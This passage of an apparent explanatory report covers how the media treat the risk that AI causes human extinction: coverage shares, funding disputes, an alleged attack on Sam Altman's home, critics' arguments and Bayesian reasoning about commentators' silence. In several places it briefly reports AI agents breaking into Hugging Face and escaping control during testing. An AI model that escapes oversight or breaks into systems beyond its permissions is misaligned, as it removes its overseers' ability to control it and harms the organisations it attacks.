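
| Type of harm | Share of the articles |
|---|---|
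| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as loss of privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one article can report several harms. Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 of the 42,853 articles on AI that the researchers collected, which is less than 3 percent by this count. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, at 9.1 percent compared with 6.8 percent.

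These figures are rough. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so paywalled newspapers are probably under-represented. When they checked the language model against 1,060 harms they had sorted by hand, it had put about 15 percent in a plainly wrong category. A passing mention in an article's last paragraph also counts as much as *Time*'s June 2023 cover, which read "The End of Humanity".

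A critic could add that frightening articles get more readers. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a media researcher who wrote *The Techlash*, collected examples for Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. A *Guardian* journalist said his article on AI's worst cases had drawn five times as many readers as its companion on the best cases. An essay on the race to "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website the day it came out. So extinction may well make up more than 7 percent of what people read. But the *Guardian* journalist was comparing his article with one about good news, and a story about a wrongful arrest might also have drawn more readers than the good news did.

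*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a companion study of six countries by the same researchers, found that 20 percent of American articles on AI's harms covered "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That category includes extinction, but it also includes chatbots with weak safeguards, which left-leaning outlets tended to write about under this heading. Extinction's share of the coverage is therefore much smaller than 20 percent.

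More recent work also suggests that extinction gets a small share of coverage. *Disappointment or hype* (2026), an analysis of three leading American dailies, found that they emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. In *Perceptions of AI*, Sanchis (2026) covered 6,006 articles from 500 outlets between January and June 2026 for CARMA, a firm that measures media coverage. The top four of the 16 storylines she tracked were productivity, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and the arms race between countries, and did not include "AI as an existential threat". The loss of human oversight was the risk that got most attention in 2025, but by 2026 journalists were writing more about cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons. CARMA's count ends just before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so it excludes the months when extinction was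 most in the news.

Even modest coverage of extinction risk could take attention from AI's present harms. In late 2023 someone who works in AI governance, and who admitted to being closer to the people worried about extinction, looked for evidence of this. One test used Google searches since January 2022 to estimate how searches for 14 topics and people associated with present harms moved with searches for existential risk, after allowing for general interest in AI. For ten of them, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Interest in copyright and AI ethics seemed to fall, while interest in Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, and in Emily Bender seemed to rise, with the largest increase for Bender.

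This method works only if nothing else affects both kinds of search, which is unlikely. A newspaper profile of Bender that also discussed extinction would raise both. Funding is easier to interpret. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after that spring's open letters, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

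The evidence from policy is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later rescinded, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as extreme risks, and Buolamwini called it quite comprehensive. At the British government's Bletchley Park summit the following month, three of the four roundtables on risk covered matters connected with extinction. The organisers said other international bodies were already handling bias and misinformation.

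We can't tell from this what would have happened without the extinction headlines. ChatGPT had made almost everything about AI more popular, so campaigners against present harms might have gained even more in a year without open letters. Still, the figures make it very unlikely that their funding or public profile collapsed. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later found in an experiment that reading about extinction didn't make people less concerned about present harms.

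Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, has a different concern, which these figures don't address. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money going into opposing camps had polarised the field. In her view, policymakers now see AI safety as something to embrace or, like the Trump administration, to push back against, and this undermines policy when civil rights need more attention. If she is right, present harms could get plenty of coverage and still go unregulated, because politicians would associate any AI rule with one side of the dispute over extinction risk.

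### Fear as advertising

Bender and Hanna suspect, as others did when the executives signed in 2023, that the extinction story serves the companies that build AI. A regulator preoccupied with a future superintelligence may also leave today's chatbots alone. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a master's dissertation on British news coverage, draws on the communication scholar Vincent Mosco's account of how myths about a technology can work as marketing. Such a myth can raise a company's share price regardless of what its products can do. Around 2000, investors would fund almost anything that claimed a connection with the internet. The parallel is loose, since internet companies promised to make people rich and didn't warn that their technology might be deadly.

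Fear might also help companies by making AI seem unstoppable. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. The newspapers presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain, rather than simply hyping it, and often compared it to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães thinks that treating AI as inevitable ended up serving Big Tech, and that journalists should have given more space to people who reject how companies are developing it. His criticism applies to warnings that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, but not to campaigners for a halt, who insist that governments can stop it.

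Most leaders of the most valuable technology companies had played down the risk of extinction, according to statements a freelance journalist compiled in December 2024. One would expect the opposite if fear helped sell AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, said "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia had perhaps gained most from the AI boom, told a reporter that AI was no different from how microwaves work. Tim Cook of Apple called for regulation but didn't answer the question about extinction. Elon Musk was the only serving head of a Big Tech company who had said explicitly that AI posed an existential risk, and Zuckerberg had reportedly invited him to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings.

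This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the whole industry spreads fear to make money, but it is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had to attract investors and staff when few people had heard of them. In June 2015, while he was co-founding OpenAI, Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". By November 2023 he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct. One reader of the compilation objected that someone who had used fear to win support, then dropped it once safety got in the way of profit, would behave the same way. The journalist agreed this was possible, but guessed that Altman had meant what he said in 2015.

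In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies became more openly worried. Altman wrote in April that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified". Later that year Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace won support from his main rivals, and Anthropic warned investors about existential risk. The compilation's description of an industry that plays down the danger is therefore out of date for these companies. Their warnings also seem unlikely to be advertising, because they now have much less need to attract attention through fear, and an advertiser would not normally propose slowing down its own product. A critic could answer that an agreed slowdown would benefit the leading companies by also slowing those trying to catch up.

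A reputation for caution can benefit an AI company. Sanchis calls Anthropic the standout performer of early 2026 because its media visibility rose sharply after it clashed with the American government, though that dispute was over export controls and the military use of AI, not extinction. Companies also have a simpler way to get good press. *Disappointment or hype* found that articles were more positive when only developers or vendors commented on their own tools. In Sanchis's sample, chief executives made up almost half of the people commenting on AI.

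Warnings may have helped AI companies more by inspiring people to start them than by raising share prices. Weiss-Blatt quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying in 2024 that its ideas had clearly and heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Musk and Altman are the best-known cases. Helping to start the AI race would be a far more serious harm than raising a share price. But these men came across the idea in books, on forums and at conferences, years before newspapers covered it regularly. Their example is therefore a stronger argument against persuading a few powerful people than against telling the public.

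### Who pays for the warnings

David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI and cryptocurrency, blames what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative view of AI. Weiss-Blatt credits three donors with the spread of hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk from AI: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud. She complains that reporters quote these organisations' warnings but rarely mention who funded them or which movements, such as effective altruism, shaped their ideas. Her example is the Future of Life Institute, which received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021 and is no longer a small nonprofit.

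Weiss-Blatt wants journalists to ask who is issuing an extinction warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work, but she doesn't ask them to denounce every warning. That is a reasonable request, and a newspaper could meet it in a sentence. She is less convincing when she calls the extinction scenarios "riddled with holes" and adds that at this point their validity hardly matters. A think tank's funding is a reason to check its argument carefully, but it can't show where the argument goes wrong, and it does little to explain why Geoffrey Hinton left Google.

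Donors do pay for some of what the public sees. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on creators ($1.2 million a year), and groups such as ControlAI also sponsor them. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for early-career reporters to work in newsrooms, has received money from some of the same donors but says they have no input into what its reporters write. AI companies also have financial ties to newspapers. The *Washington Post* has a content partnership with OpenAI, according to a notice on the Inquirer's article about the movement.

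The industry also spends heavily on politics. The Inquirer reports that Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump have backed super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on American elections. Sacks has launched his own. One of the largest super PACs, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That is more than eighty times what the Future of Life Institute plans to spend on creators in a year. But the comparison leaves out the hundreds of millions of dollars that donors worried about existential risk have spent in other ways over the past decade. Both sides are well funded, so funding is a poor guide to which side is right.

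These super PACs accuse the "doomers" of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, and there is a real conflict of interest. Moskovitz and Tallinn, who have funded much of the work on existential risk, were also early investors in Anthropic. A donor with shares in the company has more reason to support rules that a large, careful company can satisfy than a ban on its main product. Anthropic itself gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. Anthropic says that governing AI well requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. Daniel Kokotajlo told the Inquirer that advocates don't raise the alarm to help AI companies, but he also saw a real risk that many of them were "too cozy" with those companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much.

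Sacks's claim about public opinion is harder to defend. For donors to have turned consumers against AI, their message would have to reach many people and be the one they repeat. Existential risk appeared in about 7 percent of the articles on AI's harms up to late 2024, and other storylines were more common in the first half of 2026. In CARMA's analysis of objections to AI in news coverage, job losses were the largest specific objection, at 13 percent, and people don't need donors to make them worry about losing their jobs.

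### Despair and violence

People who believe that AI will probably kill them soon may decide that nothing they do matters. Horváthová cites a related argument by the sociologists of technology Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman, that people who see technology as driven by its own logic become passive and try to adapt to it instead of deciding what it should be. In the British trial, extinction made people less willing to act than other harms did. Despair could explain this, but so could disbelief. A prediction of near-certain death within two years is more likely to cause despair than a prediction of a one in ten chance over a century, which leaves people plenty they can do.

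Violence is a rarer but more serious danger, and the attack on Altman's home is the main example. According to KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026), prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, travelled to San Francisco intending to kill Altman. They say he threw a Molotov cocktail at the house early on 10 April, starting a small fire on a gate. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was injured. The charges include two counts of attempted murder, to which he has pleaded not guilty.

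The best evidence of his motives is a three-part document that police say they found on him, which Thubron describes in *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity*. The first part, "Your Last Warning", advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors, and listed names and addresses. The second discussed "our impending extinction". The third was a letter telling Altman that if he survived, he should take it as a sign from the divine. If the document is his, he believed the extinction claim and used it to justify murder.

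His motive is much less clear. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home charged* reported that he had been active on a PauseAI discussion forum two years earlier, but that nobody knew what had turned him from online discussion to violence. Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reported that in June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. In July his lawyer said that he had been in acute psychosis at the time and accused the district attorney of oversimplifying the case. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that a judge had set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

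If he was psychotic, the extinction claim would still be relevant, since people who lose touch with reality often build their delusions from ideas around them. But it would be harder to rule out that he would have attacked somebody else over another idea. His time on the forum also suggests that he had found the subject through an activist community by 2024, well before the heavy coverage of 2026. Two days after the fire, someone in a passing car appeared to shoot at Altman's house, but this second incident adds little evidence. Police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a gun, and Thubron reports no connection with beliefs about AI.

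The Future of Life Institute and PauseAI both condemned the violence. Altman was more careful than his colleague Chris Lehane, who blamed "doomers" for it. Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", but in the same post he called fear about AI justified. Lehane's argument is also difficult for OpenAI to make, because Altman, its chief executive, gave the public the same warning when he signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

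Weiss-Blatt's version of the argument is stronger because it concerns what the belief could lead people to do. Someone who thinks the survival of the species is at stake may conclude that anything is permitted, and she cites talk of burning down laboratories and shooting developers. Advocates of a halt can answer that violence still wouldn't work, because killing one executive would leave every company able to keep training models and would make governments less willing to listen to the people asking them to intervene. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes by states enforcing an international agreement, not violence by individuals. That distinction is sound, but a frightened or disturbed reader may not observe it.

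A single attack can't show how often warnings lead to violence. With an audience of millions, even a tiny chance that any one person turns violent could lead to another. Advocates who expect this have good reason to change how they speak. They can condemn violence before it happens as well as afterwards, give frightened people something lawful to do, and direct their own anger at the lack of regulation instead of at named executives. Journalists already do something similar when they report suicides. Their guidelines allow them to report the death but tell them to leave out details of the method and to say where readers can find help.

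## What a commentator's dismissal or silence shows

Few people have time to study the argument that AI could cause human extinction, so most rely on how writers and scientists they trust respond to it. If a favourite columnist laughs at the claim or never mentions it, her readers may conclude that it has no merit. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on whether she dismissed the claim or ignored it, and on her reasons.

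### Which responses are arguments

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon told the American television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) replied on 10 September in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Marcus expects machines to become superintelligent eventually. But he argues that a superintelligent machine that wanted power would still need some way to kill every last person, and that he has never seen anyone who fears extinction explain this well. This is a rebuttal, because someone could answer it by describing a plausible method. However, it addresses only extinction, and an existential catastrophe could also leave people alive but permanently powerless.

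The same week, the computer scientist Cal Newport denied that AI would become capable enough, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He wrote that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that making language models bigger won't produce one. This is an argument too, and progress in AI can support or weaken it.

Comparing the claim that AI could cause human extinction to science fiction doesn't show that the claim is false. Novelists have imagined time machines, which nobody has built, but also submarines and video calls, which now exist. On 15 May 2023, soon after Geoffrey Hinton left Google, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote that it was important to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". That July, the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought the claim sounded more like religion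 than research, a comparison that is no more informative.

Other commentators dismiss the risk. In September 2026 The Indian Express' *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* placed AI behind nuclear weapons and rising seas in the queue of threats. The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, by a writer who had practised hiding from Soviet missiles under a school desk, came closer to an argument by pointing out that people have predicted the end of the world before and it hasn't come. But nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction, so anyone who looks back will find that humanity has always survived, however lucky it has been.

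The science writer Philip Ball questioned motives in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* on 7 October 2026. He wrote that the AI industry had imposed this story on everyone else, and that journalists had hardly asked what qualified Coxon and Evan Hubinger to predict extinction. This criticism matters to a listener who worries only because the people building AI are worried, since she is relying on their judgement and honesty. But, like questions about funding, it doesn't show whether the argument is sound. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* warned that "they're just trying to scare us" comes too easily to people who already distrust AI companies. Its writer was just as scornful of engineers who each announce a personal percentage for the end of the world.

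The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (30 September 2026) quotes Michael Vermeer of the research institute RAND, who calls forecasts of human extinction from AI "prophecies" because they all depend on assumptions that nobody can test. That is a good reason to distrust a precise forecast, but the assumption that nothing will go wrong is no easier to test. Vermeer has also done the harder work of rebuttal, studying with colleagues whether AI could wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate. They concluded that this would need human action and that anyone attempting it would face major obstacles, but they couldn't rule it out.

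In June 2023, a week after the Center for AI Safety's statement, the AI researcher Andrew Ng said he didn't understand the worry about extinction. In *Existential Risk?*, he said he respected some of the signatories and asked for a conversation about realistic risks. Others have said nothing. As of December 2024, Apple's Tim Cook had not commented on the question of extinction.

### The *Nature* editorial

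At the end of June 2023 the scientific journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Besides the distraction argument, its editors gave two reasons. One was that talk of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to build it, which brings AI companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The other was that such talk lets a small, homogeneous group of executives and engineers dominate the discussion. The AI Now Institute, a research group whose director the editors quoted, reproduced both reasons on its website.

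Both reasons concern the effects of talking about extinction, not its likelihood, so the risk could be real even if both are correct. Yet the editorial ended by contrasting "fearmongering narratives" with "actual risks", as if the question were settled. The economist Tyler Cowen, himself a critic of the people who fear extinction, complained in *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) that the editors had dismissed those people's concerns without engaging with them.

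In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) asked the journal to reconsider. Both had a stake, since Matthew Connelly directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the philosopher Huw Price had been its academic director. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) expands their reply and argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency departments test many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending home one person who is having a heart attack is much worse than wasting a test. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In both cases, the people whose mistake would do more harm have to meet a higher standard of proof. Price concludes that anyone who wants to set extinction aside needs an exceptionally strong case, and he argues that *Nature*'s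 editors can't have had one when leading AI scientists disagreed with them.

Suppose the chance of extinction is 1 percent. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million, which is roughly how many people died in the Second World War. ("Expected" means the average over many imagined repetitions. In reality, either everyone would die or the disaster wouldn't happen.)

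Price puts the acceptable risk far below 1 percent. As a crude upper limit, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights. If the chance of extinction were one in ten million, the expected number of deaths would be 800. But the aviation figure is per flight, and at 100,000 flights a day it still means several serious accidents a year. Price doesn't say whether his limit applies to a year, a century or each new AI model.

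The principle also needs a lower limit. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing all seven people on board, NASA engineers put the risk of such a failure at about 1 in 100 launches, or 0.07 expected deaths per launch. A threat to eight billion people reaches the same figure at a probability of about 1 in 114 billion, and one could assign that probability to almost any wild story. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary thief who talks a man out of his wallet by promising an astronomical reward that is just barely possible. Price replies that the problem doesn't arise for AI, because the probabilities people give are far larger. His case against *Nature* therefore depends partly on whether those probabilities mean anything.

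### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor think estimates of the probability of extinction by AI mean very little. In their July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider how a forecaster might justify such an estimate to a sceptic. Insurers use records of past accidents, but extinction by AI has no comparable precedents. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a deadly asteroid strike from thousands of small impacts and some physics, but nobody has a similar theory of technology and politics. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

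These judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together AI experts and superforecasters, who have training in forecasting and strong records on other subjects. They spent months trying to persuade one another how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100. The last column below multiplies their estimates by eight billion.

| Estimate | Probability | Expected deaths |
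|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 75th percentile | 12% | 960 million |
| AI experts, median | 3% | 240 million |
| Superforecasters, 75th percentile | 1% | 80 million |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | 30 million |
| AI experts, 25th percentile | 0.25% | 20 million |

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record can't show which estimate of extinction risk to trust. If one forecaster always gave the true probability and another did the same but never went below 1 percent, the second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. But such rare events would make up so few of their forecasts that reliably showing the first was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Someone with an excellent record on elections could therefore greatly exaggerate the risk of extinction without anyone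 being able to tell.

If the true probability of extinction were one in a million rather than 1 percent, the expected number of deaths would fall from 80 million to 8,000. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a 1 percent risk, taken at face value, could justify measures as drastic as stopping AI development. They don't want governments to take such measures based on an estimate made without a method.

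This is a good objection to using 1 percent of eight billion as the whole case for a ban, but it doesn't support *Nature*'s headline. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to academic forecasts of extinction, and they want governments to adopt policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible. People can't choose such policies without discussing the risk. Price puts the burden of proof on those who would ignore the danger, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who would restrict people's freedom. Both can be right, because an unnecessary ban could deprive people of new medicines, which is much worse than losing an afternoon to an unnecessary parliamentary hearing.

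Rough estimates may be good enough for some decisions. As an invented example, suppose independent safety audits are justified if the risk exceeds 0.1 percent, and a worldwide ban only if it exceeds 2 percent. Both medians in the table would justify audits, but only the AI experts' median would justify the ban. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that even the superforecasters may have overestimated the risk many times over.

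Their case is weaker when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, a claim they promised to defend in a later essay. One reader replied that the uncertainty applies to this claim too. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that a restriction would raise it.

### Newport and the cloned dinosaur

A couple of weeks after Ezra Klein interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky in October 2025, Newport published the essay in which he misread the joke about "Johnny-come-lately kids". He mainly complained that Yudkowsky had explained at length why superintelligence would be disastrous but never how anyone would build it. Newport imagined a speaker at a bioethics conference describing the best fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus*, and the audience interrupting to ask why he expected to have one.

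This is a largely fair criticism of the interview. It is a weaker criticism of the book, which argues about what would happen if someone built a superintelligence. People can work out what a superintelligence would do without knowing when it will arrive, just as they can discuss the consequences of a war that may never happen. But the demand to stop training larger models now does depend on timing. One of Newport's readers thought that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone and supported a ban on building one. The reader did not support a ban on better language models, because people would lose something useful and many experts doubt that the next model will be the dangerous one.

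Another reader, a safety researcher who also doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence, changed the analogy. In his version, tens of thousands of experts are spending billions on cloning a *Tyrannosaurus*, nearly everyone agrees that they will succeed sooner or later, and some founders of the field warn that it might kill us all. A talk about fences would then be quite sensible. He asked Newport whether he thought superintelligence was impossible, more than 20 years away, or possible within 20 years. Newport didn't say in the essay. He wrote only that he would start worrying once somebody convinced him it was close, which is a strange rule for a danger that might take decades to prepare for. But he could fairly reply that spending doesn't guarantee success. Another commenter gave the example of fusion reactors, which are always said to be 15 years away.

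Newport also wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond basic demonstrations. That was the easiest of his claims to check, and it was soon out of date, as AI systems began writing large amounts of working software. By September 2026, another reader was telling him that models had gone within the year from below 2 percent to a complete solution on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning without language. The reader exaggerated slightly, since ARC Prize, which runs the test, says the best model scored 99.9 percent with features its maker designed, but 62.7 percent under standard conditions. Even the lower score is a large improvement, although a puzzle test can't show that superintelligence is near.

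The rest of the essay is about the people who fear extinction. Newport thinks they had worried about rogue AI for so long that when ChatGPT appeared, they took it as vindication and went from asking what would happen *if* superintelligence came to asking what would happen *when* it came. He describes their "evangelical conviction" and says they respond to questions with dismissal or anger. His account may explain why they believe what they do, but it can't show that they are wrong, since virologists had also worried about pandemics for decades before 2020.

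He could have found a better example of bad manners than Yudkowsky's joke. When Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay, the podcast Doom Debates, which covers extinction risk, responded with an episode called *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024). The episode notes said that the essay contributed nothing and that Narayanan and Kapoor had misunderstood the basics of reasoning with probabilities. They had in fact explicitly accepted that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and had objected to how policymakers use estimates of extinction risk.

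### What silence is worth

Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is serious, and a commentator who writes mainly about schools has never mentioned it. You guess that there is an 80 percent chance she would stay silent if the risk were serious, and a 95 percent chance if it were not. With these invented numbers, her silence should lower your estimate only slightly, from 10 percent to about 8.6 percent.

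Out of 1,000 imagined cases like this one, the risk is serious in 100, and she stays silent in 80 of those. It is not serious in 900, and she stays silent in 855 of those. She is therefore silent in 935 cases altogether, and the risk is serious in 80 of them:

80 ÷ 935 ≈ 8.6 percent

Your belief falls from 10 percent to 8.6 percent, because she would probably have said nothing in either case.

A commentator's silence tells you more if you know that she has studied the argument and usually writes about dangers she finds convincing. The probability that she stays silent might be 0.3 if the risk is serious and 0.9 if it is not, in which case a 10 percent belief that the risk is serious should fall to about 3.6 percent. But someone who has spent weeks on a famous argument and found a flaw has a good reason to publish it. If that lowers the second probability to 0.5, your belief falls only to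 about 6 percent. So it also helps to know whether she tends to write about ideas she rejects.

Silence from many commentators is weaker evidence when their decisions aren't independent. With the original numbers, 20 commentators who decided independently to say nothing would reduce your belief from 10 percent to below half a percent. But commentators read one another, and many avoid a subject because their colleagues do. If 19 of the 20 are following the first, their silence adds almost no evidence to hers.

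In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews describes making this mistake. After attending an effective altruism conference in 2015, he wrote a Vox article criticising the movement's attention to AI. He had assumed that if the danger were real, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for it. Eleven years later, he thinks both groups were worse at prediction than he had supposed, or had less reason to try. Most computer scientists hadn't expected the methods behind today's AI to succeed so quickly, so their silence in 2015 was poor evidence about what would happen if those methods succeeded.

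Silence often has more to do with a person's job than with the risk. Scientists are wary of making claims outside their field, and reporters usually need an event to write about. Politicians may fear looking foolish. Some members of Congress praised Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book in private but wouldn't endorse it in public. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers at AI companies choose sensible-sounding words for the press, although he has heard the same people express fear.

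A subject can also become stale. Nobody had shown the warnings of 2023 to be wrong by March 2026, when the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* recalled them and remarked that people had since moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

Declining a debate can look like evasion even when the commentator has an answer. In the autumn of 2026 Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker on X to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. On 23 November he published a reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), that takes most of an hour to read.

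### How advocates make dismissal easier

Pinker's essay opens with the passage from *AI 2027* in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, then remarks that 2027, the year its authors had considered most likely, was about six weeks away. The joke is slightly unfair, since the killing in that passage happens in mid-2030 and, as Pinker mentions, the authors' median dates were later than 2027. But they chose the title, and a sceptic was able to use it against them before the year began.

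In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 essay, Dario Amodei says that some of the people who spoke loudest about AI risk in 2023 and 2024 made a backlash inevitable. He says they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. As the head of an AI company, Amodei has an obvious reason to prefer moderate demands. He is also describing an impression, and politicians might have lost interest anyway once AI began to make money. His own later warning about a swarm of AI agents shows how hard it is to describe this danger without sounding like science fiction.

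Cowen gave more practical advice in 2023, telling people who feared extinction to stop relying on blogs, tweets and six-hour podcasts and to publish peer-reviewed papers with formal models, because nothing else would persuade most scientists. Experts need to know exactly what an argument assumes before they can check it, and that is hard to find in a long podcast. But journal publication is slow. Price and Connelly finished their reply to *Nature* in July 2023, less than a month after the editorial, but Price's journal article didn't appear until the following May, when probably few of the editorial's readers were still waiting for an answer.

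### Commentators who changed their minds

Matthews now says it is "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong in 2015. He means that he should have taken seriously the possibility that AI would transform society. He doesn't claim that everything the people he criticised believed about its dangers has proved correct, but he trusts them more because their recent forecasts have done well. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews expected the total to reach $650 billion to $700 billion. But a good forecast of spending is weak evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill anyone. Matthews discloses that he now works for the philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which he first came across while reporting on effective altruism.

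In 2023 the economics blogger Noah Smith argued that language models couldn't destroy humanity because they could only talk. They would have to persuade people to destroy themselves or teach somebody how to do it. He changed his mind about that premise in February 2026, in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, where he admitted he hadn't foreseen that the same models would write and run code. He now worries most that a terrorist could get an AI to design a hundred deadly viruses and hack into automated laboratories to make them. He still thinks an army of robots is a distant danger, and that an AI clever enough to control the physical world would probably prefer to live in peace with us.

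In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, Smith (2026) wrote that humanity's destiny was mostly out of its hands. When readers asked about his change in tone, he said his pet rabbit's illness had made him gloomier. A change in a columnist's tone sometimes reflects his personal life rather than news about AI.

Newport changed his mind about the AI companies' motives. In June 2026, according to the blog post *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026), he treated an Anthropic report about AI that might design its own successor as a classic example of a scary-sounding company document. By September he thought that people at OpenAI and Anthropic sincerely believed they were building a superintelligence, and that this belief, more than money, had led to reckless experiments like the one that ended in the Hugging Face break-in. He still called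 superintelligence a fairy tale, but he now wanted someone to intervene against the companies. This brought him closer to the campaigners' demands, though he still rejected their main reason for them.

The break-in also affected someone who already worked for an AI safety organisation. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a forum post from September 2026, the writer recalls scoffing at the idea that an AI might decide to escape while a laboratory was testing it. The writer had been giving a 5 to 15 percent chance of catastrophe, but as an expression of mood, without really believing that anything so extreme would happen. That estimate is a clear example of what Narayanan and Kapoor describe, a feeling presented as a number.

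Opinion has also moved the other way. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and disappointed many users, Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* reported that people who feared AI were coming to their senses. In 2026 the AI policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *AI #162*, thought that influential Americans had largely stopped saying AI was hitting a wall, but that the belief remained common in academia and among Western European elites. He expected it to return if another disappointing release gave people an excuse.

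If Ball is right, many commentators are reacting to the latest product, and a listener should give little weight to which way they lean in a given month. Smith's change of mind is more useful because in 2023 he had given a reason for his view, rather than only calling the danger science fiction. When models began to write and run code, he and his readers could see which part of his argument had failed.

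## Whether exposure changes what people believe

Most people never publish their reasons for changing their minds about AI, so researchers who want to know whether warnings of extinction change ordinary readers' beliefs have to show them some warnings and ask questions. The most reliable method is a survey experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people to see different material and compare their answers. Random assignment should make the groups much alike beforehand, so a clear difference afterwards probably comes from the material.

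### Five headlines about extinction

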